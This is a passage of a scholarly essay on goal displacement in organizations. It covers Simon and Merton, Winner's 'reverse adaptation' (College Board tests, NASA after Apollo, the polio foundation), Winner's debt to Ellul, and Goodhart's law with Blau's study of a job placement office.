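All this assumes that an organization has a goal for its rules to displace. Herbert Simon questioned that assumption in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964). He argued that people in organizations usually look for an action that satisfies a whole set of requirements, rather than one that serves a single goal, and that calling one requirement the goal and the rest constraints is largely a matter of convenience. A manufacturer of animal feed, for example, may look for the cheapest mixture that meets certain nutritional standards. An observer could call low cost the goal and nutrition a constraint, or the reverse, but the manufacturer has to satisfy both either way.

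A naturalization office also has many requirements. It should admit people who have settled in the country, treat applicants alike, follow the statute, keep out of foreign policy and stay within its budget. When it refused Balchen, it met several of these but failed to meet the first. Merton could say that a rule had replaced the goal only because he had already decided that the goal was to help deserving applicants. Someone who cared more about equal treatment might say the office had done its job.

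The best reply is to drop the assumption that an organization has a single goal but keep the idea of displacement. People adopt many requirements because they help meet other requirements. A residence rule, for example, exists to help an office judge whether applicants have settled, and nobody would have wanted it for its own sake. Displacement has occurred if officials keep insisting on such a requirement when it no longer helps meet the one it was meant to serve and no other requirement gives them a reason to insist. To show this, a researcher needs to know why the organization adopted the rule and what officials do when that reason no longer applies, but does not have to rank all the organization's goals.

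Simon distinguished between requirements that guide the search for a course of action and requirements used to test one already found. An official who wants to help an applicant looks for a way to do it and then checks that the rules permit it. An official for whom following the rules has become the goal starts from the rules and looks for a decision that nobody could fault, and the applicant gets whatever help that decision happens to allow. Both officials face the same requirements and will probably reach the same result in ordinary cases. An observer can see the difference between them when several decisions are permissible and only some help the applicant.

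A drawback of this reply is that there may be no fact about which purpose a rule has displaced if nobody recorded why it was made, or if its makers wanted different things from it. Balchen's case comes close to this. The bureau gave a reason for its refusal that had nothing to do with attachment to the rule, and a researcher would need evidence about what its officials could have done for Balchen before accusing them of forgetting their purpose.

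## Winner's reverse adaptation: NASA after Apollo and the College Board tests

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) used the term "reverse adaptation" for people changing their purpose to suit the tools, methods and organizations they already have. They still have a purpose in mind, whereas Merton argued that officials may go on applying a rule after they have lost sight of its purpose.

One of Winner's smaller examples is the fashion for "reading dynamics", the speed-reading method associated with Evelyn Wood, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. He had nothing against reading fast where it was appropriate. But slow reading leaves time for thought, and Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had read. Someone who finishes the course and then judges an evening's reading by the number of pages has changed what he wants from books to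 match the speed the method could give him.

### Tool use in a straight line

Winner thought that tool use in an advanced industrial society rarely follows the sequence most people picture, in which a person has an end in mind, compares the instruments that might achieve it, uses the best one, and judges the result by the original end. He reasoned that few people take part in every stage. A family that buys electricity usually has no say in the power company's goals, how engineers design the network or how operators run it. The family takes part only at the last stage, by enjoying the product, which Winner called "utilization" to distinguish it from use. Employees take part in the middle, where they have to keep the equipment running, and Winner expected to find important cases of reverse adaptation there.

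Winner thought that technology was still connected to human wants and decisions. In his comparison with a car, somebody is still driving, but the relation between driver and car is not always the one we would expect from the straight line. He also accepted that markets influence which inventions people develop. His claim is about how people arrive at their ends, so it could be true of a society in which people freely approve every decision. That also makes it harder to test than a claim about machines that nobody can stop.

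### Why people stop asking what it is for

Winner found two mechanisms in the literature that could make people judge everything by efficiency, speed and measurable output. One is a habit of mind. The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans, wrote of a "technological ego" that puts problem-solving, measurement and control ahead of playfulness, fantasy and feeling. He compared it to a dictatorship within the personality. Winner thought people get used to meeting technical standards at work and then apply them to leisure, learning and conversation. He did not say this had to happen, but he found it hard to see how it could be avoided in the long run.

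Kohn's survey gives this idea mixed support. It suggests that habits can spread from a man's job to the rest of his life, but the outlook Kohn found in bureaucratic workplaces was not the narrow one Keniston described.

The other mechanism is the way people set up a decision. Winner took it from Jacques Ellul, who argued that people tend to assume they already know their ends and so discuss only the best way to achieve them. Everyone favours happiness or justice, so nobody examines what the words require, and the words stop influencing what people do. The remaining questions are all about how to do something, and people settle them using standards designed for judging equipment. Suppose a town council is choosing between two routes for a bypass and compares them on cost and journey time. Some members might prefer a town with fewer cars, but nothing on the agenda gives them a chance to say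 so.

None of the councillors in this example has to be obsessed with efficiency, so a different agenda might be enough to get them discussing the purpose again. A new agenda would help less with people who had absorbed Keniston's habit of mind, since they would probably apply the same standards to any agenda.

### From mobility to the motor car

Winner thought that general ends such as mobility, health and comfort turn into desires for particular instruments. The desire to move about becomes the desire to own a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Each instrument also depends on others. A car is of little use without roads, fuel and mechanics, so people who want cars have a reason to support the whole network. Winner remarked that each time he switched on his electric typewriter, he voted for everything the power company Consolidated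 Edison had connected.

Winner's example covers both people whose ends have changed and people who have no other way to achieve the ends they always had. If a woman wants a car to get to work and would happily give it up for an equally good train, her end is still getting to work. But in a town built around cars there may be no train, and then neither she nor anyone else can easily find out whether she values the car for itself, since she may vote for a new road in either case.

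He later suggested an exercise that might help to separate them. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann recounts that Winner asked his students to go a week without a technology they depended on and write down what happened. Students who still met friends without their phones, and missed nothing, would have learned that the phone was only a means. If they couldn't meet anyone, they would have learned that they were dependent on it, which is not quite the same as valuing it for itself.

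### Tests that fit the answer sheet

Measurement is especially important to Winner's argument because it determines how people judge whether a means is working. A measuring technique registers some things and leaves out the rest, and the people it measures have to adapt to it to be assessed properly.

Winner's example is the tests that the College Board set for American university applicants. A computer scored them, so they could measure only the abilities that a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil in a four-hour exam. Students and teachers learned which skills raised scores. Winner wrote that it was not unusual for pupils in their last year of high school to spend most of their time practising for the tests. The tests required no writing, and people began to worry that basic writing skills were deteriorating as a result.

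The College Board had good reasons for using short answers. It began in 1900 with long written examinations, which Time's *New College Boards* reports it dropped after 41 years. A survey had found that one examiner gave a geometry paper 33 and another gave it 67. The short-answer tests took a single day and, as Time noted, were easy to grade. Applicants could fairly object to a mark that depended on who read the paper, so the Board gave up the value of long written answers for more consistent marking. Reverse adaptation would begin only if people came to think that the abilities recorded on the answer sheet were what schools should teach.

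To show that this was happening, Winner quoted Albert Sims, a vice-president of the College Board, from a *New York Times* article of January 1976. Sims said teachers had told the board that unless it required writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not ask for it. This is thin evidence, since it is a second-hand prediction and does not show how much writing schools set. Electives may also have been a cause. In The Harvard Crimson's *Bowdoin to Alter Entry Policy*, Moll, speaking for Bowdoin College, complained that many schools had compromised basic training in language by offering non-essential electives.

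The teachers' complaint also suggests that some of them still cared about writing. A teacher who would set essays if the test rewarded them has changed how she teaches, but not necessarily her view of what education is for. Her position is much like that of the claims clerks in Kerr's insurance company. Her pupils may be a better example of reverse adaptation, because they might never learn that writing is worth doing for any reason other than the test.

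Universities also continued to care about writing, although they did not always measure it by asking students to write. In April 1976, *New placement test checks writing skills of students* (Cuykendall, 1976) reported that the University of Oregon would use the Test of Standard Written English, a multiple-choice test, to decide which new students needed a remedial writing course. If the university's staff regarded the test as a cheap way to sort students, it was a proxy for writing ability. If they came to think that writing well meant spotting errors in other people's sentences, they had changed their goal to fit the test.

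According to the Harvard Crimson, several colleges, including Harvard, asked for a writing sample in the College Board tests, but the proposal failed because it was "financially not feasible". Bowdoin responded by requiring a recommendation from each applicant's English teacher. It had already stopped relying on test scores, which 58% of the previous year's freshmen had not submitted. Bowdoin kept its goal of assessing applicants' writing and looked for another means, as people should under the straight-line picture.

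The test itself eventually changed. According to Education Week (1988), a College Board panel thought an essay would send schools "a very strong message" about writing, although one participant, a Mr Litten, said the board did not aim to influence the curriculum. The board soon became more open about its influence. Its *Beyond Prediction* promised that the proposed tests would do much more than predict college grades.

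The University of California, which had 178,000 students, then put pressure on the board. The Harvard Crimson's *Board Proposes Changes to SAT I* reports that the university's president had recommended dropping the SAT, the board's main test. The Daily Bruin (2014) credits the university with a major role in the campaign for the writing section added to the SAT in 2005. When the board announced in 2014 that the essay would become optional, a committee of the university's academic senate objected that writing was critical for success at the university.

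Winner overstated the problem when he called such measurements "purely self-fulfilling", because a large customer could still get the test changed. However, the change came 29 years after Sims's remark, and the essay requirement lasted only about a decade. The reformers also accepted much of Winner's diagnosis. They tried to restore writing by adding it to the test, which makes sense if schools teach what the test rewards. Machines can now also mark essays, so cost is less of an obstacle than it was.

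### Five patterns in large systems

Winner believed that reverse adaptation was most important in large technical systems such as railways, power networks and the aerospace industry. He used "system" to mean both the equipment and the people, who still think and act. His argument begins with the dependence of these systems on things they do not control. A power company needs fuel, customers and favourable laws, and if it loses any of these, the rest of the network may suffer. Its managers therefore plan ahead and try to control more of what the company depends on.

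Goals set from outside are another source of uncertainty for managers, because a legislature can cancel a programme and customers can decide they want something else. Managers who already try to secure their fuel supply have a similar reason to try to secure demand for what they produce. Winner argued that they then treat the system's ends like any other supply and adjust them to the system's needs. He described five forms this can take.

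- **Controlling markets.** Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner listed three ways in which a large firm can escape the market. It can buy its suppliers or sales outlets, use its size to dictate prices, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance.
- **Controlling regulators.** Railways, oil companies and utilities have often dominated the agencies that were meant to regulate them. Winner thought that public bodies provided the best examples, and named the Army Corps of Engineers.
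- **Seeking a mission.** When an organization has achieved its purpose or its product has become outdated, its leaders look for a new purpose that will keep its staff and equipment in use.
- **Shaping needs.** Firms use advertising and product design to make people want what they are best able to produce. Winner refused to call the resulting needs false, since a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does feel the need. His objection was that such needs are not independent of the firms that meet them.
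- **Finding a crisis.** Managers who want to expand can publicize a threat or a shortage. Winner accused the Department of Defense of keeping several threats in preparation, so that it could announce a "gap" in American defences whenever interest in new weapons flagged. A shortage may be perfectly real, but outsiders often have to rely on the organization's own figures to judge how serious it is and what else could be done.

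The patterns can occur together. Winner noticed that power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis. He suggested calling this "double reverse adaptation."

Not all five fit his definition equally well. A manufacturer that buys its steel supplier, or a railway that gets the decisions it wants from a regulator, weakens an outside check on its ends but may keep the same ends. Shaping needs fits the definition best, because buyers' wants change to match the product. A search for a new mission also fits if the leaders choose the mission because it suits what they already have.

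### NASA looks for something to do

NASA is Winner's main example of the search for a mission. It had landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, and by the mid-1970s it had proposed a space shuttle, short-take-off aircraft, exploration of Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. Winner joked that NASA had once asked for money to send astronauts into the unknown and now wanted to fly businessmen from Daly City to Lake Tahoe. He thought all the proposals rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up the aerospace "team", the large organization of people, techniques and equipment that had reached the Moon, and so somebody had to give it something to do.

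Winner then hypothesized that if people consider a system important to society, and a new purpose is crucial to the system's survival, they will support that purpose whatever its objective value. The aerospace industry shows how this could happen. The country may not need a particular aircraft, but the manufacturer needs the contract, and cities such as Seattle and Los Angeles depend on the manufacturer. By the time the proposal reaches Congress, many people have a reason to consider the aircraft necessary.

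NASA's history after Apollo only partly supports the hypothesis. The agency's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, before the first Moon landing, and the government cancelled the last planned flights to the Moon. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972, but not the large space station or the crewed flight to Mars that NASA had hoped for. NASA's importance therefore did not protect most of its plans. But the shuttle kept the agency flying people into space, so its approval fits Winner's hypothesis.

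NASA's original purpose is also unclear. Congress created the agency in 1958, three years before President Kennedy made a Moon landing the target, and gave it responsibility for aeronautics as well as space. If its purpose was to explore space and improve aircraft, then the Moon was one project among several, and reverse adaptation isn't needed to explain a new aircraft or a probe to Jupiter. Winner quoted no NASA documents to show how the agency chose its proposals. A scientist might want a probe to Jupiter even if there were no team to keep together, but it is harder to argue that a project is wanted for its own sake when its supporters mostly talk about the team.

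### The polio foundation after the vaccine

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the polio charity Perrow used to show how hard it is to tell means from ends, had faced the same difficulty two decades earlier. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, and thousands of volunteers raised money for it. By 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all American donations to health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer. In 1955 it could announce that the Salk vaccine worked.

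David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied the foundation in these years. His book *The Volunteers* (1957) is mainly about its local organizations and their volunteers, according to the review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the foundation's problem as what would happen to the volunteers' energy and devotion once their job was done. The leaders answered it in 1958, after Sills's book had come out, by shortening the name to the National Foundation and turning to other diseases, including birth defects. The organization has called itself the March of Dimes since 1979.

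This is goal succession, since the foundation made the change openly. But openness does not distinguish goal succession from reverse adaptation, because NASA also made its proposals in public after reaching the Moon. Goal succession refers to the change itself, while reverse adaptation is one explanation of how people came to choose the new goal, so a single change of mission can be an example of both.

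Determining whether it was both would require knowing which alternatives the leaders considered and why they rejected them. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, recalled part of the foundation's search in an oral history published by Columbia University. On 12 April 1955, the day of the vaccine announcement, reporters asked the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, what it would do next. They quoted him as saying that mental health was the greatest single problem facing the American people and that the foundation was considering it. He had begun with a need and asked whether the foundation could meet it. He eventually chose arthritis and birth defects, but Lasker did not know why.

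Perhaps he thought medical research was more likely to succeed there, or perhaps birth defects suited an organization that had learned to raise money with pictures of sick children. If the second explanation is right, the foundation's fundraising methods helped determine its goal. Time's *Foundation Fight* described the foundation quarrelling with another large charity over which had the right to help patients in one field of disease. People who cared only about the patients might have welcomed a second donor, though they could also have worried about wasteful duplication.

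The most useful test of a new goal is whether the leaders would have wanted someone to pursue it if their own organization had not existed. O'Connor might well have said yes about birth defects. Supporters of a project that appeals mainly because it saves the team would find that harder to say. But an organization with trained staff and willing volunteers can do some things more cheaply than a new one could, and it is reasonable to consider that when choosing what to do next. Adapting an end to the available means can be objectionable, however, when people were promised something else.

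### Winner's unrun test

Winner denied that reverse adaptation was inherently wrong. He complained that people keep describing technology as a tool for chosen ends when this often isn't what happens, and so their expectations keep failing. His jokes about Lake Tahoe suggest that he was less neutral than this, but his argument does not depend on disapproving of reverse adaptation.

He also denied that his five patterns were universal. Sometimes people choose an end first and then find the means, and sometimes the two processes mix. He hypothesized that reverse adaptation would become more important as large systems came to dominate more areas of life. He suggested testing the theory by working out how much of the US federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, reflected each process, but said that this was not his present purpose.

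The test would be hard to run because a budget records what a shuttle cost but not whether legislators funded it for what it could do or to keep its builders employed. Many probably wanted both. Researchers would have to study the decisions behind a sample of budget items and agree in advance on what counts as a choice made for the sake of the means. They would also need figures from several decades, because Winner predicted a trend. Without such work, his examples show that reverse adaptation can happen but give little idea of how common it is.

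### Does a system want anything?

In *Thinking about Technology*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt objected to Winner's whole way of writing about technology and called him "unrelentingly ideological" (quoted in Shrader-Frechette, 2000, *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*). Pitt held that tools and technical systems are neutral, and that philosophers should start with what we can know about a specific technology and its effects. Much of his criticism concerned Winner's writing on nuclear power, but one remark also applies to reverse adaptation. He wrote that people who fear "reified" technology, an abstraction treated as a thing that can act, "really fear men".

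In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner does write about systems that fear extinction, seek missions and discover crises. Following Pitt, one could replace each of these sentences with one about administrators who want to keep their jobs, contractors who want orders, and members of Congress with a factory in the district. The result would look like ordinary interest-group politics, and it is not obvious why explaining it requires a theory of technology. *Critical Constructivism* describes a related objection from scholars who study how people design technology. They deny that technology follows a single track or is bound by "imperatives", since other designs are usually possible.

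Shrader-Frechette replied that judging technology by moral standards is not a fault in itself, and that anyone who objects to it must show that the standards are wrong. She also denied that all technology is neutral, because some of it serves only the purpose people designed it for, such as indiscriminate killing. Pitt trusted people to correct serious technological mistakes, but she pointed out that the company Johns Manville had covered up the dangers of asbestos for years. She agreed with him that many ethical and political analyses of technology contain bias and rhetoric. Her reply defends Winner's right to criticize technology well, but it does not explain how a system could have a goal that the people in it do not share.

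Winner offered a better answer in his own book, where he argued that who holds power in a large system matters little. Any intelligent person in that position, given accurate information about the equipment and everyone who depends on it, would have to make much the same decisions. If so, the interests of particular administrators are only part of the explanation, since their successors would act as they did.

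We can check this by looking at organizations whose leaders were replaced by outsiders. New leaders helped some of the Californian union branches that Voss and Sherman studied change course, which is evidence against Winner. But a union branch has no launch pads to maintain and no city that depends on its orders. A fairer test would be a space agency or a power company under a new head with no stake in its existing projects. If the new head soon proposed the same projects as his predecessor, Pitt would have to explain why replacing the leader had made so little difference.

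## What connects Winner to Merton and Michels

The officials Merton described value a rule for its own sake, much as the speed-readers in *Autonomous Technology* value speed. Merton quoted a phrase about an instrumental value that becomes a terminal value, and Winner used similar wording when he wrote that speed makes sense as an "instrumental value" in some technical work but that people now admire it in itself. Merton's article was 37 years old when Winner's book came out, and sociologists knew it well, so Winner may have taken the idea from him.

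The shared phrase is weak evidence, because philosophers commonly use "instrumental value" for the value of anything people want only for its results. A citation would be much better evidence. *Autonomous Technology* has more than 650 notes, so if Winner had knowingly drawn on Merton or Michels for this idea, he would probably have said so in one of them.

### Merton and Michels in the notes

Winner does cite Merton in one note, but on another subject. In a chapter on the origins of Western technology, he mentions Weber's book on Protestantism and capitalism and refers readers to Merton's study of science in seventeenth-century England for another view. The index has no entry for Merton.

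Winner mentions Michels once in the text, on page 147, as a founder of the theory of elites along with Vilfredo Pareto and Gaetano Mosca. The note lists *Political Parties* among six books and gives no page numbers. Winner brought up elites because he was discussing technocracy, or rule by technical experts. Researchers had looked for a group of scientists and engineers who shared a background, an outlook and a desire for power, and had found none in any liberal democracy. He thought this search rested on too simple a picture of how technology and power are connected. His own theory, which includes reverse adaptation, is more about what governs than about who governs. He therefore mentioned Michels as part of an approach he was leaving behind.

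Winner could have drawn on Michels later in the book, where he discusses Lenin's plans to run a socialist economy with capitalist methods of management. Michels had written at length about how organization affects a socialist movement. Winner's notes to these pages cite Marx, Engels, Lenin, Rosa Luxemburg and the historian Isaac Deutscher, but not Michels.

Winner also does not mention Merton in his pages on unintended consequences, although Merton had published a well-known article on the subject in 1936. Winner traced the idea from the Athenian poet Solon through Marcus Aurelius and Machiavelli to Nietzsche, Sartre and Hannah Arendt. Merton's absence here makes the other omissions harder to interpret, because a political theorist writing about unintended consequences in the 1970s had probably heard of his article. Perhaps Winner knew Merton's work and preferred to cite philosophers.

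Winner certainly knew some research on organizations. He used James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* to explain what makes a technology rational. He cited Richard Cyert and James March for the finding that departments use the information they hold to pursue their own purposes and escape central control. He also cited *Formal Organizations*, by Blau and W. Richard Scott, as evidence that many organizations do not fit Weber's model. Blau knew the idea of goal displacement well, so Winner could have come across it in Blau's work. But Winner cited only eight pages of *Formal Organizations*, and used them to question whether organizations need a hierarchy.

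Winner might also have heard about goal displacement as a student at the University of California at Berkeley. Lipset and Philip Selznick, both former students of Merton who had written about Michels, taught sociology there in the 1960s, and people rarely footnote what they pick up from lectures and conversation. This is only a guess, and Winner's preface describes a different inspiration. He recalled a university that had defined itself as "a vast research, training, and social service mechanism", and a December 1964 speech that urged students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop.

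### The writers Winner did use

In another note, Winner said that he could not acknowledge everything he had learned from Ellul, the philosophers Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas, the historian Siegfried Giedion and the critic Lewis Mumford. He joked that if he had not seen farther, it was because there were giants standing on his shoulders. Merton happens to have published a book on the history of the original saying in 1965, which shows how easy it is to find a connection between two writers when one is looking for it.

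Ellul was the most important of these writers for reverse adaptation. Roughly a quarter of the 119 notes to the chapter that introduces the idea cite him. Of the ten notes to the section on reverse adaptation itself, five cite Ellul and two cite Keniston, the psychologist who wrote about the "technological ego". The other three cover a newspaper article on the College Board, some economists' work on invention, and Winner's own comment on the word "use".

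Ellul wrote about "technique", his word for all standardized, efficient methods. *Technique and Control*, an introduction to his sociology, explains that the word covers machines, formal organizations such as bureaucracies, and goal-directed habits of thought. Merton's government office and Winner's power company are therefore both examples of technique.

Ellul complained that people discuss methods and never their ends, and this led him to argue that nobody was really choosing, since the most efficient method always won. In his view, a person who compared the results of different methods was only a recording device, and a machine could do the same job. This is an exaggeration, because people often disagree about which results to count. For example, a hospital can treat more patients per day or spend longer with each, and people can't settle which is better by calculating efficiency.

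Ellul also described how ends come to fit the means. Modern industry needs long-term plans, and a plan fails if people don't want what it provides. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul wrote that the problem is "to modify human needs in accordance with the requirements of planning". This is very close to reverse adaptation, much closer than anything in Merton's article, where officials do not acquire new ends to suit their equipment.

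Winner wrote that he had taken premises and observations from an existing body of literature and tried to "probe, extend, and refine" them. He also disagreed with some of that literature, including Ellul's belief that a central state would eventually control technical systems because only the state could coordinate them all. Winner replied that large systems that could shape their own ends would have both the inclination and the power to resist. For example, an aircraft manufacturer that can persuade a legislature to want its next aircraft is unlikely to accept a central planner's decision that the country has enough aircraft.

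Ellul's account of planning resembles that of the economist Galbraith. Winner drew on Galbraith to explain how large firms escape the market. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith contrasted the textbook sequence, in which consumers' wants guide producers, with a "revised sequence", in which producers shape those wants. Reverse adaptation extends this idea from firms and their customers to public agencies, legislatures and people's private lives.

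Winner took from Marcuse the argument that a society can be rational in its parts and irrational as a whole. A system that changes the ends to suit itself is extremely irrational if being rational means choosing suitable means for one's ends. But the same system is a model of rationality if being rational means arranging the parts of a system so that they work well together, since it has brought even its own purposes under control. Winner also cited *Eclipse of Reason* by Marcuse's colleague Max Horkheimer, whose first chapter is titled "Means and Ends". With so many writers on the subject to draw on, he did not need to get the idea from the sociology of bureaucracy.

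### Merton's foreword to Ellul

Merton and Winner have one documented link, through Ellul. According to *Technique and Control*, the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended Ellul's *La technique* (1954) to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, an American research centre. The centre and Merton then recommended it to the publisher Alfred A. Knopf, which published John Wilkinson's translation in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. In his foreword, Merton defended the book against the charge that it attacked machines, though he also saw shortcomings in it.

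Merton described a civilization committed to "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". In a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, a Christian audio journal, he added that technique "transforms ends into means", so that people value what they once prized for itself only if it helps them achieve something else. Technique also turns means into ends, he wrote, and "know-how" takes on an ultimate value.

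Winner very probably saw this foreword, which begins on page v of the 1964 translation. He relied on that translation more than on any other book, and he cites it throughout his own, including its preliminary pages xxv, xxviii and xxix.

Both halves of Merton's formula fit Winner's smaller examples. Reading was once an end in itself, a pleasure and an occasion for thought, but the speed-reading course turns it into a means of taking in information. Speed was a convenience and has become an end, something to be proud of.

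The formula fits Winner's larger examples less well. When NASA's leaders looked for a new mission to keep their team at work, they did not reduce space exploration to a mere means, nor did they have to value rockets for their own sake. In his foreword, Merton does not discuss people choosing an end because it suits the means they have. Ellul's remark about modifying human needs is much closer to that idea.

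The foreword shows that Merton recognized in Ellul's book a process he had himself described in 1940. It does not show that Winner got the idea from Merton, because Merton was introducing Ellul's argument, which anyone who read the book would find there at length. The dates also make Merton a less likely source. Winner's quotations about ends that have become abstract come from another of Ellul's books, *The Presence of the Kingdom*, which first appeared in French in 1948, sixteen years before the foreword.

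Scholars seem to have paid little attention to whether Winner's idea descends from Merton's. Mars Hill Audio comes closest, by placing the passage from the foreword next to the definition of reverse adaptation. But it describes Ellul, Merton "and others" as having noticed the same phenomenon, and does not claim that any of them learned of it from another.

### Older ideas about means and ends

The resemblance could also come from an older source that all these writers shared, and Weber is the most obvious candidate. He was Michels's mentor, Merton started from his model of bureaucracy, and Winner cited him on rationality. *Technique and Control* also places Ellul firmly in Weber's tradition, as extending his theory that calculation and methodical procedure were spreading through every part of life.

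However, a writer can belong to a tradition without having learned from its founder. In an autobiographical passage that Winner reproduces, Ellul said that he read Marx's *Capital* by chance at nineteen and kept its "method of interpretation" even after he became a Christian, but he did not mention Weber. Weber also left open how officials come to forget what their rules are for, so his influence can explain why later writers were interested in the same subject but not why they gave similar answers.

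The German sociologist Georg Simmel did offer an answer in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). He argued that civilized life puts more and more steps between a wish and its fulfilment. Nobody can keep the final purpose in mind at every step, so it is sensible to concentrate on the next step. People who do this for long enough may stop thinking about the purpose altogether. The extreme case is money, which is the purest means because it is useless in itself and can buy almost anything. A miser who never spends it has turned it into an end.

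Simmel applied the idea to technology too. He complained that people were so delighted with the telegraph and telephone that they overlooked whether they had anything worth saying. This could almost be one of Winner's examples, but neither Simmel's name nor his book appears in *Autonomous Technology*, and the English translation of *The Philosophy of Money* came out only in 1978. Winner could still have read Simmel in German, since he cited works by Martin Heidegger and Max Scheler in that language, or picked up Simmel's ideas from writers he had read in English.

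The philosopher Hans Vaihinger went further and stated a general law that means tend to outgrow their ends. In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), he argued that thinking began as a tool for staying alive and became something people pursue for its own sake. They then apply it to problems it was never suited to solve, such as why the world exists. This is rather like Merton's claim that discipline goes beyond what the office requires.

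Wundt's "heterogony of ends", the adoption of unplanned effects as new purposes, is closer to Winner's idea. The effort to reach the Moon, for instance, produced a large, skilled workforce, and keeping it together then became a reason for further projects. Winner cited neither Vaihinger nor Wundt, but the idea that means can turn into ends had long been familiar by the time he wrote, and he could have met it almost anywhere.

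### Three mechanisms compared

The mechanisms differ enough to make borrowing less likely. They also lead to different remedies.

| | Michels | Merton | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what changes** | The aims of salaried leaders, and the party's policy with them | What officials feel about their rules | The ends of users, employees and the people who run or pay for large systems |
| **What replaces the end** | The safety of the organization | The rule | A different end that suits the available means |
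| **Cause** | Leaders depend on the organization for their living and position | Discipline, secure careers and pride in familiar routines | Systems need customers, money and political support, and people apply technical standards outside work |
| **Usual result** | A larger organization with a more cautious policy | Rigidity in unusual cases | Expansion into new activities |
| **What might undo it** | Competition for office, and leaders who can afford to lose it | Discretion in cases where the rule fails, and less fear of blame | Going without the system for a time and choosing ends afresh |

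Suppose a new drug nearly empties a tuberculosis hospital. Merton would expect the nurses to go on enforcing rest hours that the few remaining patients no longer need. Michels would expect the directors to avoid any quarrel with the government that might lead to closure. Winner would expect the hospital to look for another illness that requires a long stay, with support from the town whose residents work there. All three could happen in the same hospital, but an observer could see the first in the wards, while the second and third would require records of what the directors wanted and why.

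Michels and Winner are closer here than either is to Merton, since both describe organizations that try to survive. They disagree about who is responsible. On Michels's account, directors with another good job waiting might let the hospital close, while on Winner's, the directors who replaced them would face the same building, staff and town, and would probably try to keep it open.

This is why Winner proposed a more drastic remedy, which he called "epistemological Luddism" after the English workers who broke textile machines. He suggested that people disconnect part of a system for a while, without smashing anything, to see what goes wrong, and then ask whether they want it back in the same form. He also suggested that society stop repairing some systems as they break down. He admitted that the likely result would be some chaos and confusion. This limits the method to systems that people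 can safely do without, such as a road that a town closes for a month, and rules out essential ones like the water supply.

The method would work quite well on Merton's officials. An office could suspend a minor rule for a few weeks and see whether anyone outside the office noticed. It would work less well on Michels's leaders, because they would decide what to suspend and would be unlikely to start with things that benefit them, such as their own salaries.

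### Origin, precursor or parallel

On the available evidence, Ellul is a much more likely source of reverse adaptation than Merton or Michels, as is Galbraith for the part about markets. The work of Merton and Michels is best described as a parallel to Winner's. "Precursor" is correct if it means only that they wrote first, but the word usually suggests an influence that nobody has demonstrated. A draft or letter in which Winner discussed Merton's 1940 article could change this conclusion, as could lecture notes from Berkeley.

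If Winner had taken the idea from Merton, his examples would mainly show that a reader who already believes in goal displacement can find more of it. The resemblance between their ideas is stronger evidence if he reached a similar conclusion by looking at power companies and aircraft manufacturers instead of government offices. Even then, it is weaker evidence than two fully independent observations would be, because both men had read Weber and knew Ellul's book.

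## Goodhart's law and the waiting-time targets of English hospitals

Merton and Winner wrote about people whose goals had changed. Charles Goodhart's law instead came from the failure of economic statistics in the 1970s, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Economists had found fairly stable relationships between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and central banks hoped to use them to control inflation.

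In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that some weakening of these relationships was to be expected after the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74. He was struck that they broke down most badly for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

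Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a statistical regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when economists collected the data. For example, from December 1973 the Bank of England penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks wanted profits as much as before, but some lending moved into bills that did not count as deposits, so deposits became a worse guide to how much people were borrowing.

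The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, while studying how to evaluate social programmes. He wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, police lowered the crime rate by recording serious offences as minor ones. This corrupts only the indicator, but Campbell's version also covers changes to the work itself, as when police stop investigating crimes that are hard to solve.

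The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on university audits that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She took it from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had objected that this way of thinking blames only the target, so people look for a better target and never ask whether the measure was good to begin with. Strathern's sentence is also too strong if taken literally, because a measure can lose some accuracy and still be useful. AI researchers have since taken up the partly mathematical question of how much accuracy a measure loses when it becomes a target.

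### Blau's job interviewers

Sociologists had described the effect two decades before Goodhart's remark. For *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Blau observed a public employment office where interviewers matched unemployed people with vacancies. At first the agency counted only how many interviews each one held, which gave them a reason to hurry through clients and little reason to spend time finding anyone a job. A new head of department then introduced eight measures, including the number of placements and the ratio of placements to interviews.

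Interviewers now paid more attention to placements, but some also hid vacancies from colleagues so they could fill them themselves. When a client on a temporary layoff was about to return to his old job, an interviewer could confirm this with the employer, write the job up as a vacancy and refer the client to it. The agency's records then showed a placement, although the client would have gone back to work anyway. Blau also compared two sections of the office and found that the one whose members competed less filled a larger share of its vacancies.

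In *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), V. F. Ridgway used Blau's findings along with studies of Soviet factories. He found problems with single measures, multiple measures and composite scores. In another agency Blau had studied, investigators had a quota of eight cases a month. Those who were behind near the end of the month picked quick cases and left the long ones for later.

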